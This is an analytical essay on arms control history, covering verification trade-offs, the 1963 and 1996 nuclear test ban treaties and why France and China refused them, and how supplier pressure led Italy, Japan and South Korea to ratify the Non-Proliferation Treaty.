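Coe and Vaynman support these accounts with cabinet papers and memoirs, but officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can also cite the need for secrecy. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership decided its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The arms races in the three settings make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

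### Which technologies can rivals limit?

What inspectors learn depends partly on the technology they inspect. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe classify military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely a rival has to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector would see. They divide the history of 24 technologies into 29 episodes because a few, such as rockets and drones, changed category over time.

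| Military and civilian uses | Extent of use | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16, including 3 that victors imposed on defeated states | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1, without verification | Cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 |

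Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, which can make inspections easier to accept. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can check what it is doing. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that their country was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

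The strongest evidence that the choice depends on the technology as well as the rivals' relationship comes from 1979. In June the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, but over the same period, when they were just as hostile to each other, they failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the planned American space shuttle to count as a weapon. The Carter administration insisted that the shuttle had no such purpose but struggled to find a way to prove it.

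A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, but by the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in hardened silos. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities in 1962, which favours Vaynman and Volpe's explanation, although the United States still needed satellites to photograph the silos.

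Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. They did the coding themselves, and one choice looks convenient for the theory. They describe both chemical technology and modern biotechnology as having narrow military and wide civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Yet they group chemicals with the narrow technologies, where they expect inspections to be possible, and biotechnology with the wide ones, where they expect failure. Both placements match the treaties that followed, since the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological one does not.

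In their data, Vaynman and Volpe also count multilateral export controls and limits on defeated states as arms control, alongside limits that rivals accepted for themselves. A high rate of agreement in one category therefore does not mean that rivals restrained each other that often.

Vaynman and Volpe leave out components such as microprocessors, since a chip is not a weapon in itself. But they predict that states will fail to limit military AI, because it will look like civilian AI and because access to its inner workings could reveal other secrets. They suggest instead regulating what states do with such systems, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their prediction assumes that inspectors would need to examine the systems themselves. A limit based on counting chips would involve a different trade-off, and their data are of little help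 in judging how severe it would be.

### Does hostility predict who joins?

Verdier found that countries in an enduring rivalry were slower to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This finding comes closest to a direct test. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar also studied which states ratified the treaty and when.

Verdier measures rivalry by counting militarised disputes, which captures past conflict rather than what leaders believed. A government may expect better behaviour from an old enemy under new leadership, or fear a neighbour it has never fought. Rivalry also makes nuclear weapons more useful to a state, so a state that was slow to ratify may have wanted to keep the option of building them. Verdier's estimate cannot separate that motive from doubt that a rival would comply.

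Vaynman argues that states are more likely to sign formal agreements when they are unsure whether the other side will cheat than when they are confident either way. States that are confident of each other's restraint can rely on informal understandings, and a state that is confident its adversary will cheat signs nothing. When formerly cooperative states lose confidence in each other, they hedge by exchanging some information. A state that had expected cheating and becomes less sure may risk an agreement, but only with extensive monitoring.

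If p rises from 0.1 to 0.45 in the worked example, the state still thinks the rival is more likely hostile than not, and it would refuse any deal without inspection. If inspection cut the loss from being cheated to 3 without giving away secrets, the threshold would be 0.43, below p, and the state would sign.

Vaynman compiled a data set of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that domestic political volatility, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes agreements more likely on average. She uses volatility as a proxy for uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, so she does not test whether a more hostile adversary makes a state slower to join an agreement.

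Vaynman's leading example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had written months earlier that Reagan was in serious political trouble at home. She believes these doubts probably helped the treaty, although a single case can't show that the two sides would have failed without them.

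Neither Verdier nor Vaynman tests the effect that an outside enemy should have on a supplier regime, which is to make states join sooner.

### Rivals that signed anyway

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" four years before he signed the INF Treaty with it. The Quincy Institute points out that the superpowers concluded many of their nuclear agreements amid intense distrust, and some during active conflicts. Anyone who claims that hostility prevents shared limits has to explain these agreements.

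One explanation is that both sides feared war more than they feared being cheated. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first push for serious arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which deeply shook leaders on both sides. In the worked example, if the risk of war lowers the payoff of an open race from 0 to −15, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.56 without any inspection. It falls because refusing to cooperate has become more dangerous, even though the rival is no more trustworthy than before.

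The shared danger can also come from third parties. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared these challenges would make conflict between them more likely. On this account, an outside threat can bring rivals together, much as it brings suppliers together.

Another explanation is that rivals chose limits they could check from outside. Spies could watch shipyards, and satellites could photograph silos. In 1963 the superpowers avoided their dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the nuclear test ban. The Quincy Institute describes the superpower agreements as generally narrow in scope but strong on verification. These cases suggest that hostility limits the scope of agreements between rivals more than it prevents them.

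Rivals may also sign an agreement because they expect it to give them an advantage. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Signing is therefore poor evidence that a state has come to trust its rival.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that opponents with hostile designs will limit the capabilities they consider critical. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process alive. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on detection. In the worked example, inspection reduces the loss from 20 to 4 only if the state acts on what the inspectors find. The Quincy Institute replies that arms control agreements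 repeatedly slowed or even halted adversaries' nuclear programmes despite the violations. Gray's doubt is harder to dismiss when rivals can move the competition elsewhere, as they did after the naval treaties, spending less on large warships but continuing to build up other forces.

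## Why did some states refuse or delay the nuclear test bans?

A nuclear test ban lets states keep their existing weapons but makes new ones harder to develop, so it restricts a state that has barely begun testing far more than one that has finished. Governments have negotiated two such bans. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids them everywhere. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty. The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force because nine of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

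### Seven inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all tests. An open-air explosion scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but in the early 1960s experts often could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. So the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried that inspectors would spy on the way there. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution during the journey.

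Dean (1963), the American negotiator, reports in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the West demanded one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, so Washington would have asked for up to 20. Better instruments allowed Dean to lower the demand to between eight and ten in November 1962, but his Soviet counterpart offered two or three. Dean objected that a quota of that size really meant one inspection, because a government would never dare to use its last.

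Khrushchev believed that Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections a year, but Dean flatly denied it. By April 1963 the West was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to a joint letter from President Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

If 60 events went unexplained each year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would cover 5 percent and seven about 12 percent. Inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites instead, but the gap still looks small enough for a compromise. The two sides could not reach one because they disagreed about the purpose of the visits. The West wanted to catch cheating, so it thought the number of visits had to depend on the number of tremors. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary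 and that he had accepted a quota only to get an agreement, so he saw three as a concession already. Moscow also wanted to settle the number before discussing how an inspection would work, while the West wanted to know that first.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records that the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing. They said they still preferred a full ban but would accept one covering the three environments "without inspection, as a first step". The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later. Each side could check compliance from outside the other's borders, so the treaty required less trust than an uninspected underground ban would have.

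Leaving underground tests out of the ban only postponed the dispute. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, the Soviet ambassador suggested extending the ban to all environments. The American secretary of state replied that this would need adequate verification, and the ambassador repeated the standard Soviet position (Polansky, *Memorandum of a Conversation*).

### What the three signatories gained

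The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up little under the treaty, because they could continue testing underground. When China accused the Soviet government of capitulating, it answered that the treaty did not stop it from testing underground or enlarging its stockpile. Supporters of ratification read that reply aloud in the US Senate debate reproduced in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

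The treaty was also a response to public protest against radioactive fallout, and it made a weapons programme harder for everyone else, because a state starting from nothing would have to put its first tests underground or defy the ban. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Ball thought that Khrushchev wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of Chinese and German hands and to turn opinion in poorer countries against China. Harriman, writing from Moscow, also thought that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. These are American guesses about Soviet motives, but they agree with Coe and Vaynman's account of two rivals cooperating to limit everyone else.

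### France refuses an ally's offer

President Charles de Gaulle announced France's refusal at a press conference on 29 July 1963. TIME's *Cold War* quotes him as calling the Moscow agreement so innocuous that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said that it would neither slow the arms race nor remove the danger of nuclear war, and that France's security and independence would no longer be its own if it gave up its nuclear force. The French Foreign Ministry (1963) had argued in March that ending tests was not disarmament, since it destroyed no bombs.

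The United States had tried to change de Gaulle's mind by offering France something in return. In June, according to a second State Department *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador told the French foreign minister that Washington would take account of France's needs if it joined. Four days before the press conference, de Gaulle's office received the *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, in which Kennedy offered to explore alternatives that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. This meant that France might get from American laboratories some of the knowledge it would otherwise gain from tests.

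George Ball, the under secretary of state, had advised against offering France this help. He argued that de Gaulle wanted a force he could use when the United States chose not to use its own. Requiring France to place the force under NATO in return for help would defeat that purpose. Unconditional help would leave West Germany with a grievance and encourage China to demand the same from Moscow. Others in Washington feared that French tests would give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty. Ball doubted it, and the treaty survived the tests.

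The American offer to France was vague, and a more specific one might have worked. But France most valued its independence from the United States, which it could not have kept while depending on American technology.

### China sees itself as the target

Two weeks after the negotiators initialled the treaty, China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, privately told Pakistan's ambassador that "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us," according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). He also feared that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India. The messages of Harriman and Ball suggest that Chen was largely right that the treaty was aimed at China. Ball considered whether frustrating China's nuclear ambitions might be one of its principal aims.

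In public, China attacked the treaty for doing too little. On 2 August, its premier, Zhou Enlai, wrote to the world's heads of government proposing the destruction of all nuclear weapons, starting with steps that included an end to underground tests (Peking Review, 1963). China had no nuclear weapons to destroy, and its plan also required the United States to close its foreign bases, so there was little chance that Beijing would have to carry it out. In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, Sinha (1964), an Indian official, dismissed the proposal as a manoeuvre to justify a Chinese bomb. Sinha was not a neutral judge, since India had lost a border war with China in 1962. But he also cites Chen Yi's remark to Japanese journalists that China needed nuclear tests for its prestige as a first-class nation.

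China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, called the Limited Test Ban Treaty "a big fraud" that consolidated the nuclear monopoly of three powers while the United States conducted several dozen underground tests. It presented the bomb as a defence against American nuclear threats. In June 1966, China declared that it would not join the treaty under any circumstances, as the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported.

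### Hostility or unfinished weapons?

Hostility towards the founders does not explain the refusals. France refused even though it was allied with two of the three, and de Gaulle said at the same press conference that the alliance was beyond question. Hostility also did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from signing with each other less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

Unfinished weapons programmes seem to explain better why France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty. France had exploded its first device in 1960, and China had not yet exploded one. Neither had a thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful than a basic fission bomb. China first tested a full-scale one in 1967 and France in 1968, both in the atmosphere, which the treaty would have forbidden. Both governments signed a much stricter ban in 1996, once their programmes were mature. China signed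 six months after a military confrontation with the United States over Taiwan, so it did not need friendlier relations to change its policy.

Hostility still mattered because it was one reason states wanted nuclear weapons. China feared an American attack, and de Gaulle doubted that the United States would always fight for France. Both governments objected more to what the signatories could do without breaking the treaty than to the risk that they would cheat. In the terms of the earlier models, distrust raised the compliance cost by making the bomb more valuable.

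Some cases do not fit this pattern. Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam were not building a bomb but refused in support of China, so political alignment can be reason enough. Israel was working on a bomb but signed early. It has never openly tested one, and a state that hides its programme gives up less under a test ban than one that wants to demonstrate its bomb publicly. France and China have never joined the 1963 treaty, even though they began complying with it when they stopped testing in the atmosphere, France in 1974 and China in 1980.

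### Why states without weapons signed

TIME's *France* quotes de Gaulle as saying that the many states signing the ban lacked the means to test, and that asking them not to was like asking someone not to swim across the English Channel. A state with no plans to test gave up almost nothing by signing, and it gained cleaner air.

Many governments also had diplomatic reasons to sign. TIME's *Cold War* column reported that Israel wanted to look as peace-loving as Egypt, and that East Germany wanted other governments to treat it as a sovereign state. The US State Department expected more than 100 signatories. A later *Cold War* column noted that Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia were slow to approve the treaty because they did not want to anger China. China's Chen Yi asked Pakistan not to sign or, failing that, to attach conditions. Pakistan's ambassador said that staying out would cause legal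 and technical difficulties, and that Pakistan would sign with a statement calling for a ban on underground tests and eventual disarmament.

Most of the 179 states that ratified the 1996 treaty did so because it, too, required little of them. Almost all had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a test ban added no further restriction. This also explains why some took decades, since a government that gives up nothing by ratifying may be in no hurry to find parliamentary time for it. Tonga became the 179th in July 2026, and Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, quotes its UN representative as describing the step as partly a legal formality.

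### Finishing first

When negotiators in Geneva were drafting the comprehensive ban, France and China still had tests to complete. The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?* reported that President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would hold eight more tests within a year to ensure the safety of its arsenal, while supporting a treaty in 1996. The French ambassador promised that this series would be the last and said the treaty should ban all nuclear blasts, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. France stopped after six tests, in January 1996. A state that has finished testing has good reason to want a strict ban, because the ban then mainly restricts other states.

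China tested at Lop Nor, its site in Xinjiang, on 29 July 1996 and announced a halt the next day. According to the summary of its statement in Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, China said it had an effective nuclear force after more than 30 years of effort. All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers then signed the test ban on the day it opened for signature.

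| State | First test | Last announced test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1992 | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 1949 | 1990 | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1991 | Signed 1996, ratified 1998 |
| France | 1960 | 1996 | Signed 1996, ratified 1998 |
| China | 1964 | 1996 | Signed 1996, not ratified |
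| India | 1974 | 1998 | Never signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 | Never signed |

The five declared nuclear powers had all stopped testing before they signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. By then India had tested only once, in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea had never tested. Having finished testing only partly explains why the five signed, since non-nuclear states had also demanded a test ban in 1995 when they agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. States that stop testing also do not always sign. India and Pakistan both declared that they would stop after their 1998 tests, but neither has signed the treaty.

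### Forty-four vetoes

The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its three founders, so French and Chinese refusals could not delay it. It entered into force 66 days after the founders signed it. The 1996 treaty needs ratification by 44 states listed in its second annex, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

Governments deliberately chose the list of states that had to ratify the test ban before it took effect. *Call for nuclear test ban treaty* (Hinman, 1996) reported in August 1996 that they disagreed over whether the ban should wait for the "threshold" states, India, Pakistan and Israel, which could build nuclear weapons but had not openly done so. Britain, Russia and China wanted them on the list. This was a reasonable precaution for a nuclear power, which would otherwise bind itself while a new rival carried on testing, but it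 let any listed state keep the ban from taking effect by refusing to ratify.

Suppose each of the 44 required states has a 95 percent chance of ratifying and decides independently. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95 to the 44th power, or about 10 percent. If the treaty could enter into force with up to four missing, the chance would be about 93 percent. Governments do not decide independently, and the drafters deliberately put the most reluctant ones on the list, so the chance in 1996 that all 44 would ratify was probably lower than 10 percent.

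India objected both to the treaty and to being listed among the states whose ratification was needed for it to take effect. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament. It also argued that they could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, which India, having tested only once, could not do nearly as well. Indian diplomats saw the ratification requirement as an attempt to coerce a state that had said it would not join. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India could block the text there. The negotiations ended without agreement on 9 August, and supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

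India's five explosions in May 1998 suggest that it had also wanted to keep the option of testing. Pakistan had voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but would not sign before India did, and it tested two weeks after India. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has carried out six tests since 2006, so signing the test ban would have meant giving up the weapons programme it was pursuing.

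### Rivals that wait for each other

President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, but American ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, 19 short of the 67 required. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small explosions. They also feared that American warheads would deteriorate without testing, and that the laboratory programme meant to keep them reliable might not work. Supporters replied that the United States had more test data than any other country and would keep that lead if every country stopped testing. The models discussed earlier treat a state as a single actor, which is misleading here because the president judged the treaty worth joining and the Senate refused.

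China has not ratified the treaty either. Its officials have said for many years that the legislature is reviewing it, and analysts commonly assume that Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify first. Waiting would be sensible for a state with far fewer tests and warheads than the United States, although China has not made US ratification a formal condition. Egypt, Iran and Israel have all signed the treaty but not ratified it, and they also appear to be waiting.

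Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 without waiting for the United States, which never ratified it. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification, which Moscow considered necessary to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Euronews' *Трамп заявил, что США возобновят испытания ядерного оружия впервые за 30 лет* (2025). The withdrawal had few consequences for Russia because the treaty was not in force. Russia kept its signature and said that it would test only if the United States did so first. Russia was then in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it may have meant the withdrawal partly as a warning to the states arming Ukraine.

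Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees the treaty, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). That would remove the fear of going first, but six of the 44 required ratifications would still be missing, including those of India and Pakistan, which each have a rival to worry about.

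### What the monitoring network changed

The treaty's preparatory organisation already runs a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Governments can now find from a distance most of what Dean wanted inspectors to find in 1962, and they all receive the same data.

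The argument has therefore moved to smaller explosions. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports his evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan. Yeaw said that China had probably muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. China called the accusation "outright lies". Floyd's organisation found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and CSIS saw no unusual activity at Lop Nor in satellite images and found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. These findings do not rule out a test too small for the network to identify. Yeaw concluded that the treaty was "basically a fig leaf", much as its opponents in the Senate had argued in 1999.

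American policy had already begun to change. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that he had given the order to the military, although the Department of Energy tests warheads, and that some people took him to mean missile tests. Yeaw made the threat more specific in his February speech, saying the United States was ready for low-yield explosions, not the huge atmospheric blasts of the 1950s, but he gave no date.

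Specialists told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if the United States conducted full nuclear tests, other countries would do the same and use their tests to catch up. The test ban's supporters made this argument in 1999, and it still applies to large explosions. It is less persuasive for small explosions if China and Russia are already conducting them, which both deny.

*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief was still warning at the end of August 2026 that nuclear testing could resume. By then 188 states had signed the treaty, but it had not entered into force. Russian officials blamed the United States for this, and Kommersant judged in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that American policy had also put the voluntary halt to testing in doubt. The United States was working on better detection,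 and Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives to help it recognise the kind of muffled nuclear test it accuses China of conducting.

The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections, which could help settle such accusations, but only after it enters into force. Until all nine missing states ratify it, no government can use it to demand an inspection of Lop Nor.

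## Why did late joiners enter the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Most members of the test ban had already renounced the bomb under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promise never to acquire it and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) calls the disarmament clause a "watered down" response to what non-nuclear states had asked for.

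Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members at the end of 1970, the year the treaty entered into force, and 191 half a century later. In 1970, Italy, Japan and South Korea wanted nuclear power and had signed the treaty or would soon sign it, but they did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976. France, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did not join until the 1990s.

### Nixon forbids pressure

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses declassified diplomatic records to explain why Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified when they did. For several years the United States deliberately avoided pressing them to ratify. In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, asked President Richard Nixon how hard to push other countries once the United States had ratified. Nixon wanted "no arm twisting". Under a directive of 5 February, officials were not to press any country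 and were to dissociate the United States from any plan to do so. Nixon was especially anxious to avoid putting pressure on West Germany.

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Five days later Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, announced a review of whether the United States should press for ratification after all. He still had doubts in August, when Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, argued that a government that had ratified would find it harder to decide to build a bomb later. Iklé thought Japan and Italy were close enough to a decision that pressure could persuade them to ratify. The United States could, for instance, make deliveries of nuclear material depend on membership.

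O'Mahoney rejects some historians' claim that this campaign also brought in West Germany and the Netherlands, because both countries' parliaments had approved ratification before India's test and neither country was a target of the American campaign.

Canada had a more direct reason to act, because India had made the plutonium for its device in a reactor that Canada supplied with only India's promise to use it peacefully. The Canadian government reviewed its nuclear exports and announced stricter rules in December 1974. By March 1975, the CIA was reporting that Canada would make nuclear deals only with countries that had ratified the NPT.

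### The case for waiting

At first, India's nuclear test made Italy less likely to ratify the treaty. Roberto Gaja, the foreign ministry's most senior official, and the nuclear expert Achille Albonetti published articles that set off weeks of argument in the Italian press. A collection of essays included a call for Italian nuclear weapons. American, British and West German diplomats noticed that Italy was losing interest in the treaty.

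The sceptics in both Italy and Japan argued that India's test showed the effort to stop proliferation was failing. They warned that more states might follow India, and that a country that had ratified would find it harder to respond. This is the motive of keeping the option of a weapon open, but with a higher chance of needing it. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 0.8 to a state that saw a 10 percent chance of needing the weapon. If that chance rises to 30 percent, waiting is worth 2.4, so the state will put up with three times as much inconvenience before it joins.

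In June 1974 Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said publicly that ratification of the treaty was under serious reconsideration. Yoshiro Kawashima, who ran Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center, reported that open calls to keep the nuclear option had become common on the right of the ruling party, although no politician or official would have made them two months earlier.

### Uranium for Italy

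The oil embargo of October 1973 made Italy more eager for nuclear power, and its state electricity company wanted American help to finance a programme that included four new plants. In May 1974, Roberto Ducci, the foreign ministry's political director, saw no sign that delay in joining the treaty would endanger Italy's fuel supply. He observed that the United States continued to supply states outside the treaty.

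American officials tried to make Italy less sure of this. In January 1975 Iklé warned an Italian diplomat that if Italy did not ratify the treaty, Congress would assert itself, and nuclear cooperation and credits would suffer. The Canadians were blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March. They said they would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy had ratified the treaty and an inspection agreement.

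Italy tried to satisfy its suppliers without joining the NPT. In 1973 it and six other members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had agreed with the IAEA on inspections that would apply only while they belonged to the treaty. Italy asked to be exempted from that condition, but was told that the agreement would not take effect until every state concerned, including Italy, had ratified the treaty.

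The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy ratified it on 2 May together with West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told his ambassador in Tokyo that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned" their uranium deliveries on ratification. Gaja and Ducci had not changed their minds, but the American ambassador thought the pressure had worked by alerting their political superiors to the consequences of further delay.

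Moro's account is more credible because he was explaining himself to one of his own diplomats, so he had less reason to blame foreigners for an unwelcome decision. His account does not rule out European pressure, because Italy's partners could not bring their own inspection agreement into force without Italy.

### Mixed messages to Japan

President Nixon had privately advised Japan not to hurry to ratify the treaty. When he met Prime Minister Eisaku Sato at San Clemente, California, on 7 January 1972, Sato said that only a fairly technical question about inspections was holding up ratification. Nixon replied that Japan might take its time and so "keep any potential enemy concerned", then asked Sato to forget the remark. O'Mahoney reads this as encouragement to let China think that Japan might build a bomb.

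Kissinger privately confirmed the advice in June 1972. In February 1973 he assured Sato that it was still American policy and told him to ignore anyone who said otherwise. Meanwhile, the State Department was half-heartedly recommending ratification.

Word spread among Japanese politicians, and opponents of the treaty began to argue that the United States did not want Japan to ratify. Masahiro Nishibori, a Japanese diplomat, explained the problem to American officials in September 1974. He thought even a low-key word from the new president, Gerald Ford, would be decisive. Ford and Kissinger then assured Japan publicly and privately that they wanted it to join. In February 1975 the deputy secretary of state formally told the Japanese ambassador that Japan should ratify as soon as possible.

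Japan also questioned whether joining would affect its nuclear supply. Supporters of ratification argued that Japan might eventually lose American fuel if it stayed out. The United States weakened this argument in June 1974 by announcing plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. The argument became persuasive again only after Congress objected and the administration demanded inspection of all nuclear facilities in both countries, terms at least as strict as those for NPT members.

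In September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of nuclear equipment. Two months later the main supplier states met in London to coordinate their export rules, and Japanese companies concluded that their future supplies depended on ratifying the treaty. A government representative told a parliamentary committee that the tighter rules for non-members would harm Japan's energy production. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

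The United States never openly threatened to cut off Japan's fuel, and Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections during these months. The American reversal of Nixon's advice may have mattered as much as Japan's fear of losing fuel, and the records do not show how much each contributed. They do show that American support for Japanese ratification changed, although earlier writers treated it as constant.

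### Reactors for South Korea

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, had been moving towards nuclear weapons since 1970, and in late 1973 his government drew up a $2 billion plan to build them within a decade. Many scholars credit the US Congress with making him ratify the NPT. On 7 March 1975 Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a resolution to hold up a loan for a South Korean reactor, and South Korea ratified on 23 April.

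Park had decided to ratify the treaty before Stevenson's resolution. The Canadian cabinet concluded on 19 December 1974 that it would sell South Korea a CANDU power reactor only if the country ratified, and the Canadian foreign minister stated this condition in a letter on 6 January 1975. On 23 January, South Korean ministers recommended accepting it. By 26 February, a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had learned in confidence of Park's decision, although Park formally approved ratification only on the day of the resolution. As late as January, an American official had told a Canadian colleague that the United States had attached no such condition to its own dealings with Seoul.

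The historian Lyong Choi, whom O'Mahoney cites, argues that the South Korean government believed American worries about South Korea's weapons programme had prompted the Canadian letter. If so, part of the force of Canada's threat came from the United States.

Park continued the programme after ratifying the treaty, and cancelled it in December 1976 because of American threats and a lack of technical progress. He had joined the treaty to get the reactors, so his ratification was poor evidence that he had given up seeking nuclear weapons.

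### How far does pressure explain ratification?

Two earlier findings seem to contradict this account. Dane Swango concluded from diplomatic documents that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies as leverage to make states join. Matthew Fuhrmann found that, on average, NPT members were no more likely than non-members to receive civilian nuclear technology, and perhaps less likely to sign a cooperation agreement.

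O'Mahoney replies to Fuhrmann that nobody had to carry out the threats because Italy, Japan and South Korea gave in. A data set of nuclear deals records no punishment in these cases, even though fear of punishment drove the decision. Miller's count of failed sanctions also leaves out threats that worked without being carried out. Swango's conclusion is consistent with Nixon's 1969 order but doesn't account for the change in policy after May 1974.

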